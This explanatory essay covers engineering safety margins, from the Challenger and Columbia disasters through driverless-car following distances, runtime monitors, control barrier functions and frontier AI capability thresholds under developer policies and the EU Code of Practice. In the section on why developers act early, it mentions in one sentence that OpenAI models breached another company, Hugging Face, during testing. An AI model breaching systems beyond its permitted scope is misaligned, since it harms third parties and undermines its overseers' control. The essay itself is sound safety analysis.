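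In April 1985, the safety margin in a space shuttle booster's nozzle joint was nearly used up. The first O-ring never sealed and eroded by 0.171 inches. The second held but eroded by 0.032 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster project manager, imposed a launch constraint, which required NASA to resolve the problem or justify each flight. He then waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last launch.

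One of the safety checks made the erosion worse. Technicians tested each joint for leaks with compressed air, which blew holes in the putty, and the holes directed hot gas onto the rings. In the nozzle joints, rings were damaged on 12 per cent of flights when the test pressure was 50 pounds per square inch, 56 per cent at 100 pounds, and 88 per cent at 200. Engineers knew about the holes but kept the higher pressure, because at lower pressures the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing.

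Cold weather reduced the margin further. In 1985 Thiokol tested how well a squeezed O-ring stayed in contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 100°F (38°C) it stayed in contact. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact after ten minutes. When Challenger took off on 28 January 1986, the joints were at about 31°F (−1°C), 22°F (12°C) colder than on any earlier flight. A joint in the right booster failed, and all seven people on board died.

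The night before the Challenger launch, managers compared the temperatures of only the flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern. The joints between booster segments had suffered damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. All four also came after NASA raised the leak-test pressure in those joints, but even among the 15 flights since then, the chance would have been about 1 in 90.

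### Normalisation of deviance

Feynman compared the repeated flights with damaged O-rings to Russian roulette. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who published a book on the launch decision in 1996, disagreed. In her view, engineering analysis and successful flights had convinced people it was safe to fly (Aerossurance, *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). She called this process the normalisation of deviance, meaning that departures from the norm become ingrained in an organisation (Columbia Magazine, *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*). In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, she says that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

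If Vaughan is right, replacing a few reckless managers would not have solved the problem, because conscientious people following the usual procedures could have made the same decisions. But some people never accepted the damage as normal. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his management in writing that a similar failure in a joint between segments could kill the crew. His colleague Robert Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors. Normalisation explains why most of their colleagues were comfortable, but those who were worried also lacked the power to stop the flights.

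Something similar happened with the foam on the Shuttle's external tank. The specifications barred the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the Shuttle, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with available photographs. As Shuttles kept returning safely, NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance issue. It classed foam strikes as "in-family", meaning a problem it had seen before and believed it understood.

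In October 2002, a piece of foam of about four litres broke off and hit the base of a booster. NASA asked the tank's engineers to find the cause, but let the deadline slip until after two more missions. The second was Columbia's last flight, in January 2003. NASA had repeated the pattern 17 years after Challenger, which supports Vaughan's explanation. The decision to keep flying also fits Rasmussen's explanation, because managers were under pressure to finish part of the International Space Station on time.

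### Protecting a margin in service

Regular inspections can catch damage if it grows slowly enough. Suppose a crack takes 3,000 flights to grow from a detectable size to a dangerous one, and each inspection finds 80 per cent of such cracks. Inspecting every 1,000 flights gives three chances to find each crack, so only 0.8 per cent are missed. If heavier use doubles the growth rate, the same schedule gives one or two chances, and about 12 per cent are missed. These figures assume that each inspection is an independent chance, but a crack hidden behind a bracket may be missed every time.

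Near-miss reports can reveal a shrinking margin before an accident if people compare each one with the original design. NASA's reviewers instead compared new O-ring damage with earlier damage, and often dismissed it if it was no worse. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the Shuttle's problem database included foam strikes only if managers had declared them anomalies, which hid the trend. Reports also help only if someone acts on them. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although engineers were still looking for a solution. The engineer who drafted the request told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he did it because he was asked to.

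Fixed operating limits leave less room for interpretation. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, the US Navy started a safety programme, SUBSAFE, that restricted each submarine's depth and manoeuvres until independent inspectors had recertified it. But people may break a limit whose purpose they misunderstand, as Chernobyl's operators did, or grant so many exceptions that the limit has little effect. NASA's list of failures that could destroy the Shuttle and kill its crew had 4,222 items, and the agency had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

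Widening a margin may not help for long. Rasmussen expected people to adapt by working closer to the boundary, and gave ships' radar and anti-lock brakes as examples. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise coping near it. He thought this could be safer than demanding a very large margin, which would probably wear away under pressure.

A margin is also safer if the person who controls it does not benefit from reducing it. SUBSAFE's programme managers cannot change a safety requirement without approval from a separate technical authority. The Columbia board recommended a similar authority for NASA, because programme managers have to worry about cost and schedule.

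The board's evidence that this arrangement works is encouraging but limited. The Navy's reactors, which have a similar authority, had run for 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. That record is compatible with an accident rate as high as one per 1,800 reactor-years, so it doesn't show that they are safer than commercial reactors, which have had about one core melt per 5,000 reactor-years. The board also reported that 2.9 per cent of Air Force launches checked by the independent Aerospace Corporation had failed, compared with 14.6 per cent of commercial launches. Independent checking may account for much of that gap, but the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

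If changes require new approval, somebody has to recalculate the margin when a ferry moves to another port or an engine runs at higher power. But drift often consists of changes too small for anyone to report. Expiry dates on every approval and waiver would help, because they would force a review even when nobody has noticed a change. The reviewers should also ask for evidence that the system is still safe. During Columbia's last flight, managers instead expected engineers to prove that the foam had endangered the crew, while refusing them the photographs they needed to do so.

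### Are safe components enough?

Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, argues that engineers have relied too heavily on making individual parts reliable. That worked for fairly simple machines, she says, but complex systems can have accidents even when every part works as intended. At Chernobyl, for example, the shutdown rods entered the core as designed and probably made the power surge worse, so a larger margin on the rods' strength would not have helped.

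Leveson treats safety as a problem of control, and accidents as the result of inadequate control. Designers, managers and regulators set constraints on how the whole system may behave, and they need accurate feedback to enforce those constraints. She reports that methods based on this approach are more effective and less expensive than older ones, though her evidence is her own group's experience with them.

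Margins are still needed under her argument, because even good control takes time to act. A submarine restricted to shallow water has longer to recover from flooding before the pressure crushes its hull. Organisations also take time to respond, and the margin has to last until they have fixed the problem. In August 1985 a Thiokol supervisor wrote that some promising repairs to the booster joint would take several years. The Shuttle flew nine times that year. At that rate, a three-year redesign would have meant about 27 more flights with the old joint. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would have been about 24 per cent.

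Because the second O-ring held in April 1985, NASA had time to respond. Thiokol discovered the damage in June, seven months before Challenger's last flight. Managers could have grounded the Shuttle until engineers fixed the joint, but neither NASA's nor Thiokol's management called for that.

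## How are margins set when AI controls a vehicle or machine?

A self-driving car may have half a second to respond to a problem, whereas NASA had months to respond to its damaged booster joints. The software that steers and brakes the car often includes neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples. Nobody can prove from a large network's code that it will always brake in time, and no practical amount of testing can establish a very low failure rate. Engineers therefore often put the margin outside the network, in a simpler rule or controller that they can analyse.

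### A following distance with a proof

The best-known rule for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the Israeli company Mobileye developed. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from the fact that no car can rule out every accident. A car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot stop the others from hitting it. RSS instead aims for a car that never causes an accident, and turns five common-sense rules into mathematics. The first is not to hit the car in front, which requires a gap of at least

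d = v_r T + ½ a T² + (v_r + aT)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and T is the rear car's response delay. The rear car accelerates at no more than a during the delay and then brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes at no more than b_max. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, assuming it accelerates as hard as possible during that time. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last is the front car's braking distance, which reduces the gap needed.

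Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a = 3, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. With a delay of half a second, the gap must be

15 + 0.4 + 124.0 − 56.3 ≈ 83 metres

With a delay of 1.5 seconds, the distance must be 141 metres. The extra second adds 58 metres. The car covers only about 30 metres in that second, but it may also speed up, and it then needs more distance to brake.

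The proof that this works starts from the fact that a car with a safe gap can't hit the one in front unless the gap first becomes unsafe. At that moment the rule requires the car to brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and the formula guarantees enough room for it to stop. The same argument then applies from there. The proof covers any driving software that obeys the rule, including a neural network.

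### Choosing the assumptions

Each number in the formula is an assumption about how badly things could go, and a more cautious assumption makes the minimum gap longer. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. It also gives the number of cars a lane could carry per hour if every car were five metres long and kept exactly the minimum gap.

| Assumption | Minimum gap | Cars per hour |
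|---|---|---|
| Example above, with a 0.5-second delay | 83 m | 1,230 |
| Delay of 1.5 seconds | 141 m | 740 |
| Rear car never accelerates during the delay | 71 m | 1,420 |
| Rear car guarantees braking of 6 | 42 m | 2,310 |
| Rear car guarantees braking of only 3 | 125 m | 830 |
| Front car might brake at 12 | 102 m | 1,010 |
| Front car might stop instantly | 139 m | 750 |

The two-second rule would give a gap of 60 metres and about 1,660 cars an hour. Better brakes on the rear car help most, because its braking distance is by far the largest term.

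If the front car brakes harder than the rule assumes, the proof no longer holds. Suppose it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 while the rear car follows at 83 metres and does the worst the rule allows. The rear car then hits the stationary front car at about 34 km/h.

Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which accompanies a software version of RSS, suggests braking values of 4 and 8 m/s², the rule of thumb in German driving schools, though it notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s². With its other suggested values, a one-second delay and acceleration of 3.5 m/s², a car at 50 km/h needs a gap of 41 metres, compared with the 25 metres German drivers customarily leave.

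The assumptions about sideways movement are even more clearly a compromise. Two cars in adjacent three-metre lanes may each have only half a metre between their side and the lane marking. Cars can accelerate sideways at much more than 0.2 metres per second squared, but Intel has to assume that they don't, because the rule would otherwise not let them pass each other in lanes this narrow.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that choosing the parameters means trading safety against usefulness. They want regulators to make that choice, with different values for wet or icy roads.

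### Brakes, ice and hills

The main criticism is that a car rarely has the values it needs. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that worn brakes, a puddle or a bend can weaken the rear car's braking, while better tyres can strengthen the front car's. The criticism did not come from a rival, since Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, funded the work and employed one of its authors.

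For two cars travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with a half-second delay, the calculated gap was about 41 metres on a good road with both cars braking well. It was 727 metres with the rear car on ice and the front car on a surface with excellent grip. A car that always left the larger gap would be useless on a dry summer day.

Sometimes no gap is long enough. On a downhill slope at angle θ, with a friction coefficient μ between tyres and road and gravity g, the strongest possible braking is

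b = g (μ cos θ − sin θ)

On ice with a μ of 0.1, a 10 per cent slope reduces this to zero, and the car slides to the bottom.

Koopman and colleagues also found an error in the original formula, which compares only where the two vehicles come to rest. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second, which can brake at 8 metres per second squared, approaches a lorry travelling at 20 metres per second, which can brake at only 2 metres per second squared. Ignoring any acceleration during a half-second delay, the car would stop after 71 metres and the lorry after 100, so the formula requires no gap. But the car is faster at first and would hit the lorry before either stopped, unless it started about 15 metres behind. The original proof assumed that the rear vehicle had the weaker brakes, and the corrected formula covers both cases.

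One proposed solution is to divide driving conditions into many small sets, such as flat dry motorway or icy hill, and prove a safe distance for each. This keeps gaps short in good conditions, but the guarantee depends on the car correctly identifying which set it is in.

Newer systems use learning to make that judgement. *VLM-CASE* (2026) argues that no single set of parameters suits all conditions, and adapts the safety distances using a model that interprets images and text. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting traffic, infers acceleration and braking limits from how nearby vehicles have been moving, partly to avoid excessive caution. Recent movement may be a poor guide to the worst case, though, because a driver who has been braking gently can still brake hard.

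Mobileye addressed the problem of traffic flow by making interventions gentler. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) criticises existing emergency braking systems, which typically act when a collision is one or two seconds away at the current closing speed. By that measure, a car travelling at 10 metres per second could follow three centimetres behind one travelling at 9.99 without triggering the brakes. These systems also brake so hard that false alarms are dangerous. Manufacturers therefore tune them to avoid false alarms and accept that they will miss some real hazards. A system that brakes early and mildly can tolerate more false alarms and will therefore miss fewer hazards.

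By the paper's estimate, this could eliminate about 99 per cent of front-to-rear crashes. The estimate is based on an assumption that the system fails in fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous situations, not on a trial. Gentle braking makes each intervention less disruptive, but it takes more distance, so it does not shorten the required gap.

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that RSS cannot guarantee its first rule, keeping a safe distance, if the sensors miss the vehicle in front. Standard 2846, from the engineering association IEEE, lists the minimum assumptions developers must consider about other road users, and IEEE (2026) announced an amendment covering more scenarios and types of road user. But perception errors are outside the standard's scope, and the responsible working group warns on its web page (IEEE, *WG*) that the standard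 does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

### A backup controller that takes over

A safe distance can also trigger a switch between controllers. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes an arrangement in which a complex controller drives while the gap is safe. If the gap becomes unsafe, a simple controller takes over and brakes, then hands back control when there is room to spare.

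This is an example of runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches a machine and overrides its main controller with a backup when necessary. Its main attraction, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), is that engineers need to verify only the monitor and the backup. The main controller can be a person or a neural network, and developers can update the network without repeating the safety proof.

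The monitor has to act before the machine leaves its recoverable set, allowing for what the learned controller might do before the backup takes effect. Suppose a vehicle is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second, and its backup can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 40 metres to stop. But if the brakes take half a second to respond, and the learned controller spends that time accelerating at 3 metres per second squared, the vehicle travels 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 metres per second. It then needs another 46.2 metres to stop, so the monitor must step in about 57 metres from the wall.

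The guarantee depends on how accurately the engineers modelled the vehicle. If the brakes slow it at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 68 metres to stop and will hit the wall even though the monitor worked as designed.

### Saving unconscious pilots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began installing on F-16 fighters in 2014, is an example of runtime assurance in regular service. Its main controller is usually a human pilot. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. This can happen when pilots lose consciousness in tight turns or become disoriented.

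Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it rolls the aircraft level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues recount that in May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the instructor's third call, and the aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

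At the average speed of that descent, about 900 feet per second, intervening two seconds earlier would have meant acting 1,800 feet higher, with more height to spare. But fighter pilots often dive and fly low on purpose, and a system that often interrupted normal flying would give them a reason to switch it off. According to Air Combat Command, the system is required to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. It therefore waits until what the Air Force Research Laboratory calls "the last instant".

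Acting so late leaves little room for error in the map, the position estimate or the model of the aircraft. The developers could accept this partly because they had tested the one recovery manoeuvre many times. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours of test flying before the system entered service.

*Auto GCAS*, a page by the system's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. These saves are strong evidence that the system works, since an unconscious pilot has no other way to recover, but they don't show how often it fails or intervenes needlessly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98 per cent of such F-16 crashes, but a dozen saves are too few to confirm such a precise figure.

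### Control barrier functions

Auto GCAS takes full control for a few seconds. Other systems correct the main controller's commands gradually, and many of them use a control barrier function. This is a function h of the machine's state x that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out the basic theory. In its simplest form, the controller must always choose a command that satisfies

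dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)

The constant α is positive. Far from the edge, h is large and the machine may approach it quickly. As h shrinks, so does the permitted speed of approach, and at the edge h must not fall at all. If the inequality always holds, h never falls below h(0)e^(−αt), so a machine that starts inside the safe region stays there.

Take a robot that must not cross a line on the floor and whose speed, v, the controller sets directly. If x is the distance to the line and h = x, then dh/dt = −v, and the inequality becomes

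v ≤ αx

With α at 0.5 per second, the robot may approach the line at up to 4 metres per second when it is 8 metres away, and at up to 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres away. If a neural network commands 3 metres per second at 4 metres from the line, a safety filter reduces the speed to 2 metres per second, but it leaves a command of 1 metre per second unchanged.

The choice of α sets the margin. Following the limit requires braking at α²x, so doubling α to 1 lets the robot travel twice as fast at every distance but requires it to brake four times as hard. At 8 metres from the line, that is 8 metres per second squared instead of 2. If the robot's brakes are too weak for this, it can't keep to the limit and the guarantee fails.

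For complicated machines, it is difficult to find a function that respects such limits. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, get around this by repeatedly simulating a recovery manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. The state is safe if the simulated aircraft stays within its limits throughout and ends in a condition that it can hold, such as level flight. As the aircraft nears the edge of the safe region, the software mixes the pilot's command with the recovery command:

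command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × recovery command

The weight λ rises from 0, which leaves the pilot in full control, to 1, which overrides the pilot completely.

Singletary and colleagues tested control barrier functions on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights, with limits on g-force, altitude and location. They believe this was the first use of the method on a full-sized fixed-wing aircraft. The pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, and the system enforced them every time. Fourteen successes are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 19 per cent, although deliberate attacks are a harder test than ordinary flying. The pilot was also human, and a neural network might send abrupt or rapidly changing commands that no person would.

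### When the model is uncertain

The robot's limit assumes that it moves exactly as commanded. Suppose that a sloping floor adds up to δ metres per second towards the line. If the robot follows the old limit, it can drift past the line by as much as δ/α. With δ at 0.5 and α at 0.5, that is one metre. The controller can allow for this with a stricter limit:

v ≤ αx − δ

The robot then stays behind the line even in the worst case. On a level floor, it stops a metre short.

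Engineers often have to estimate δ from data. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) cites several approaches. Robust versions assume a fixed worst case, as in the limit above. Adaptive versions, which *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024) also covers, adjust as the machine operates. Others learn the machine's behaviour with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each prediction a standard deviation, σ. The designer can then replace δ with the predicted drift plus kσ, where the designer chooses k. The robot will slow down where it has little data, because σ is large there.

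This turns the guarantee into a probability. If the errors follow a normal distribution and k is 2, the true drift exceeds the allowance 2.3 per cent of the time. Over 100 independent decisions, the chance of at least one such error is 90 per cent. Raising k to 4 reduces that chance to 0.3 per cent. Errors in successive decisions are usually related, so the real chance when k is 2 would be lower than 90 per cent, but a small probability per decision still does not guarantee a safe journey. One such error need not carry the robot over the line, although it can if it lasts.

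The standard deviation can be wrong. A Gaussian process assumes that similar conditions produce similar behaviour. If all its data come from dry floors, its prediction for a patch of oil may be wrong but still have a small standard deviation, so a larger k would give little protection there.

### Counting the mistakes an agent can afford

All these methods need a description of what is unsafe and how the machine moves. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) proposes a margin that needs neither. It applies to agents that learn by trial and error to maximise a reward, such as points in a game. The margin is the number of random actions in a row the agent could take before its expected loss of reward exceeds a tolerable amount.

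They first define the criticality of a moment as

c(n) = expected reward if the agent acts normally − expected reward if its next n actions are random

The safety margin is the largest n for which c stays within the tolerance for every number of random actions up to n. In the table-tennis game Pong, the margin is large when the ball is far away, because the agent has time to undo a mistake, and small when the ball is about to reach the paddle.

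Measuring criticality requires replaying the same moment many times with different random actions, which is too slow during a live game. Grushin and colleagues instead use a measure that is quick to compute, how strongly the agent prefers its best action to its worst. They collected 1,000 moments for each agent, measured the true criticality of each moment, and calculated an upper limit on criticality, with 95 per cent confidence, for a given strength of preference. When they tested this on moments they had held back, the true criticality exceeded the limit at most 7 per cent of the time, close to the intended 5 per cent.

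They then looked at when agents lost in Beamrider, a shooting game, using agents trained by two different methods:

| | First agent (A3C) | Second agent (APE-X) |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin, in random actions | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Margin one step before the agent's destruction | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Share of losses in the lowest 5% of margins | 47% | 22% |

A supervisor who watched only the first agent's most critical 5 per cent of moments would have been watching just before 47 per cent of its losses. That is over nine times better than picking moments at random, and for the second agent it is over four times better. The figures come from 100 games per agent, so the 47 per cent could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 57.

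A game is a good place to check whether the calculated margins are accurate, because researchers can save it and replay any moment exactly. But a test in a game can't show that a supervisor would prevent the losses. The 47 per cent refers to the last step before the agent's destruction, when it may already be too late for a person to understand the situation and act, and more than half of the losses happened outside the flagged moments.

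Nobody can replay a moment on a real street hundreds of times, so the margins would have to come from a simulator. Grushin and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether those margins would carry over to real streets. Random actions are also a poor model of a faulty agent's mistakes, because an agent that consistently misreads a road sign will repeat the error, while random steering movements partly cancel out.

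The definition also misses some dangerous moments. If the agent's normal behaviour is about to destroy it, random actions can't make things much worse, so the true criticality is low and the margin looks large. The substitute measure often flagged these moments anyway, because the agent had strong preferences in similar situations. However, an agent that doesn't recognise the danger may have no strong preference.

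### The record of driverless cars

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas by the end of June 2026. It says they had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

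The second figure corresponds to about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had an estimated 58. Even with so few crashes, the reduction is very likely between 85 and 99 per cent if the human estimate is right.

The improvement varies greatly by type of crash. These are the numbers of crashes with any reported injury:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
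|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear, the type that a following distance is meant to prevent. The figures count crashes regardless of fault, so they include other drivers hitting a Waymo from behind. A car can control the gap in front of it but has much less influence over the gap behind. Sudden braking can make a crash from behind more likely, which was one of Mobileye's arguments for braking early and gently.

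Waymo produced the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and publishes enough data for others to check. Police never hear about many human drivers' crashes. Waymo adjusts for this in its figures for all injuries but not in those for serious injuries, which therefore probably make human drivers look slightly safer than they are. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways, so the results provide little evidence about safe gaps at 108 km/h.

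The figures measure the whole service, including its sensors, maps and choice of roads, so they don't show the effect of its safety margins alone. They also cover far too little driving to show that Waymo meets the target Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set in 2017, one death per billion hours of driving. At an average of 30 miles per hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles, over 100 times what Waymo has driven. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would also restart the count after every change to the planning software.

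## How do frontier AI developers and regulators use safety margins?

Engineers can state a driverless car's safety margin in metres because they know what the car must not hit. No single quantity measures the harm that a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, could do, because the same model may write software, explain chemistry and search a network for weaknesses. Developers therefore choose particular dangerous abilities and set a capability threshold for each, the level at which they say a model needs stronger safeguards. The safety margin is the distance between the model's measured ability and that threshold.

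OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses two capability thresholds. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and it then needs safeguards before release. It reaches Critical if it could create new ways of causing severe harm, and it then needs safeguards during development too. Anthropic, which makes Claude, sets its thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A model crosses one if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training make and use chemical or biological weapons. It crosses another, for AI that does AI research, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

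### Why developers act early

A developer that waits until a test shows that a model has reached the threshold will probably act too late. The model may gain ability between tests through more training or better tools. A test can also understate what the model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between the test result and what better prompting, tools or training would produce. According to Anthropic (2026), a review in 2024 found that some of the company's tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought a large underestimate was unlikely. But attackers can keep looking for better methods after the developer has finished testing, so OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a single round of tests as a lower bound.

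Safeguards also take time to build. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model in development, might have Critical cyberattack ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows that 11 days later, a significant number of Astra's computing jobs were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems. The delay matters even for an unreleased model, because OpenAI models had breached Hugging Face, another AI company, during testing that July.

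### The EU's safety-margin rule

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms that stem from the most advanced capabilities. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A Code of Practice sets out one way to meet the duties. The Future of Life Institute's online copy of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement from the experts who led the drafting. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter's rules, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years.

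Measure 4.1 of the Code asks a developer to define tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must describe model capabilities, be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using a safety margin that is "appropriate" and takes into account possible weaknesses, changes and uncertainties in:

- the sources of the risk, for example because the model becomes more capable after the assessment
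- the assessment itself, for example because tests failed to draw out the model's full ability, or because similar assessments have been wrong before
- the safeguards, which somebody might get around, switch off or subvert.

If the risk is not acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. Measure 7.2 requires the developer to send a report to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, before the model goes on the market. The developer must use the report to justify accepting the risk, detail the safety margins and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail.

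The Code does not prescribe a size or unit for the margin, so an AI developer only has to choose an appropriate one, whereas an airline pilot must approach at 1.23 times the stall speed. The Code also allows developers to express a risk in words such as "moderate", from which a numerical margin cannot be subtracted. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, derived a template framework from the Code that also includes a requirement for "appropriate safety margins".

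The gap is reasonable because the FAA could draw on decades of landings when it chose 1.23, while AI regulators have no comparable record. A number chosen now would have little evidence behind it. But without a required number, two developers can both follow the rule with very different margins. The reports may eventually help, because the AI Office will be able to compare margins with what later happened to each model, much as the Army Air Corps compared the loads its aircraft met with the loads they could carry. Outsiders will find this comparison harder, since the reports go to the AI Office and companies can keep sensitive parts confidential.

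The Code is voluntary but the duties in the Act are binding, so a company that doesn't follow the Code must show that it complies in some other way. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) dates the duties for new models from 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers from 2 August 2026. Those powers include demanding information, getting access to models and recalling them. In late 2026, therefore, a developer that justifies its margin poorly risks enforcement action as well as criticism, although leaving out a margin is not an offence in itself.

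### Calculating a trigger

The first two items in the Code's list are enough for a rough calculation. Suppose that a dangerous ability doubles every d months, that tests are t months apart and that the elicitation gap is a factor g. A model that just passes one test could be g × 2^(t/d) times as capable as its score by the time of the next. To keep it below the threshold until then, the developer must act when the score reaches

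trigger = threshold / (g × 2^(t/d))

In a hypothetical case, the ability doubles every four months, tests are six months apart and the gap is a factor of 1.5. Growth between tests multiplies the ability by 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Multiplying this by the gap of 1.5 gives about 4.2, so the trigger should be at 1/4.2 of the threshold, or about 24 per cent.

If the threshold is 100 points, a model that scores 23 has a true ability of about 35, which will grow to 98 in six months. A developer that waited for a score of 100 might see 99 at one test and continue as normal. By the next test, the model's true ability would be 420.

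The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Trigger | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4.2 | 24% |
| Ability doubles every 2 months | 1/12 | 8% |
| Ability doubles every 8 months | 1/2.5 | 40% |
| Tests every 3 months | 1/2.5 | 40% |
| Tests every 12 months | 1/12 | 8% |
| Elicitation gap of 3 | 1/8.5 | 12% |
| No elicitation gap | 1/2.8 | 35% |
| Safeguards take another 2 months to build | 1/6 | 17% |

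The trigger here depends most on growth between tests, because the growth rate and the test interval are in the exponent, as the response delay was for an unstable aircraft. If the ability grows twice as fast as the developer assumed, the trigger should be 2.8 times lower, whereas doubling the elicitation gap only halves it.

Once tests are less than one doubling time apart, doubling the elicitation gap lowers the trigger more than doubling the speed of growth. With monthly tests, the trigger is 1/1.8. Doubling the speed of growth would lower it to 1/2.1, while doubling the elicitation gap would lower it to 1/3.6. A company that tests rarely should therefore test more often, and one that already tests often should work on improving elicitation in each test.

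The 4.2-fold margin is equivalent to about 8.3 months of growth. Six of those months cover the wait for the next test, and the other 2.3 cover the elicitation gap.

Abilities may jump with a new generation of models instead of growing steadily. How the test is scored also matters, because a score of 60 per cent cannot double, and a model that solves twice as many test problems is not necessarily twice as dangerous. The calculation is therefore more useful for comparing test schedules than for setting an exact trigger.

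A model that crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research would change the growth rate. If AI halved the doubling time in the example to two months, the right trigger would fall from 1/4.2 to 1/12. A model that the developer had judged comfortably safe on other abilities, such as cyberattacks, could then reach the thresholds for those abilities before the next test.

### What the companies promise

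The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, had a numerical margin. Its tests were supposed to leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute, the computing power used in training adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic was to test a model after each fourfold increase in effective compute, or after three months of other improvements. The buffer covered the fourfold growth between tests and left a factor of 1.5 for error.

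Anthropic's buffer proved hard to apply. In October 2024, the company admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. The second version of its policy replaced the numerical buffer with informal estimates and asked for a case that the model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests.

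A better test can justify a longer interval between tests if the ability grows slowly enough. In the invented example, lengthening the interval from three months to six multiplies the growth between tests by a further 1.7. Even a perfect test would not make up for this, because it would reduce the elicitation gap only from 1.5 to 1. If the ability doubled once a year, the longer interval would multiply the growth by only 1.19, and a better test could easily make up for that.

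The current policy, version 3.4, dates from July 2026 and has no numerical buffer. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also separately analyses any model it releases that is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. If it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it does the same for that model within 30 days.

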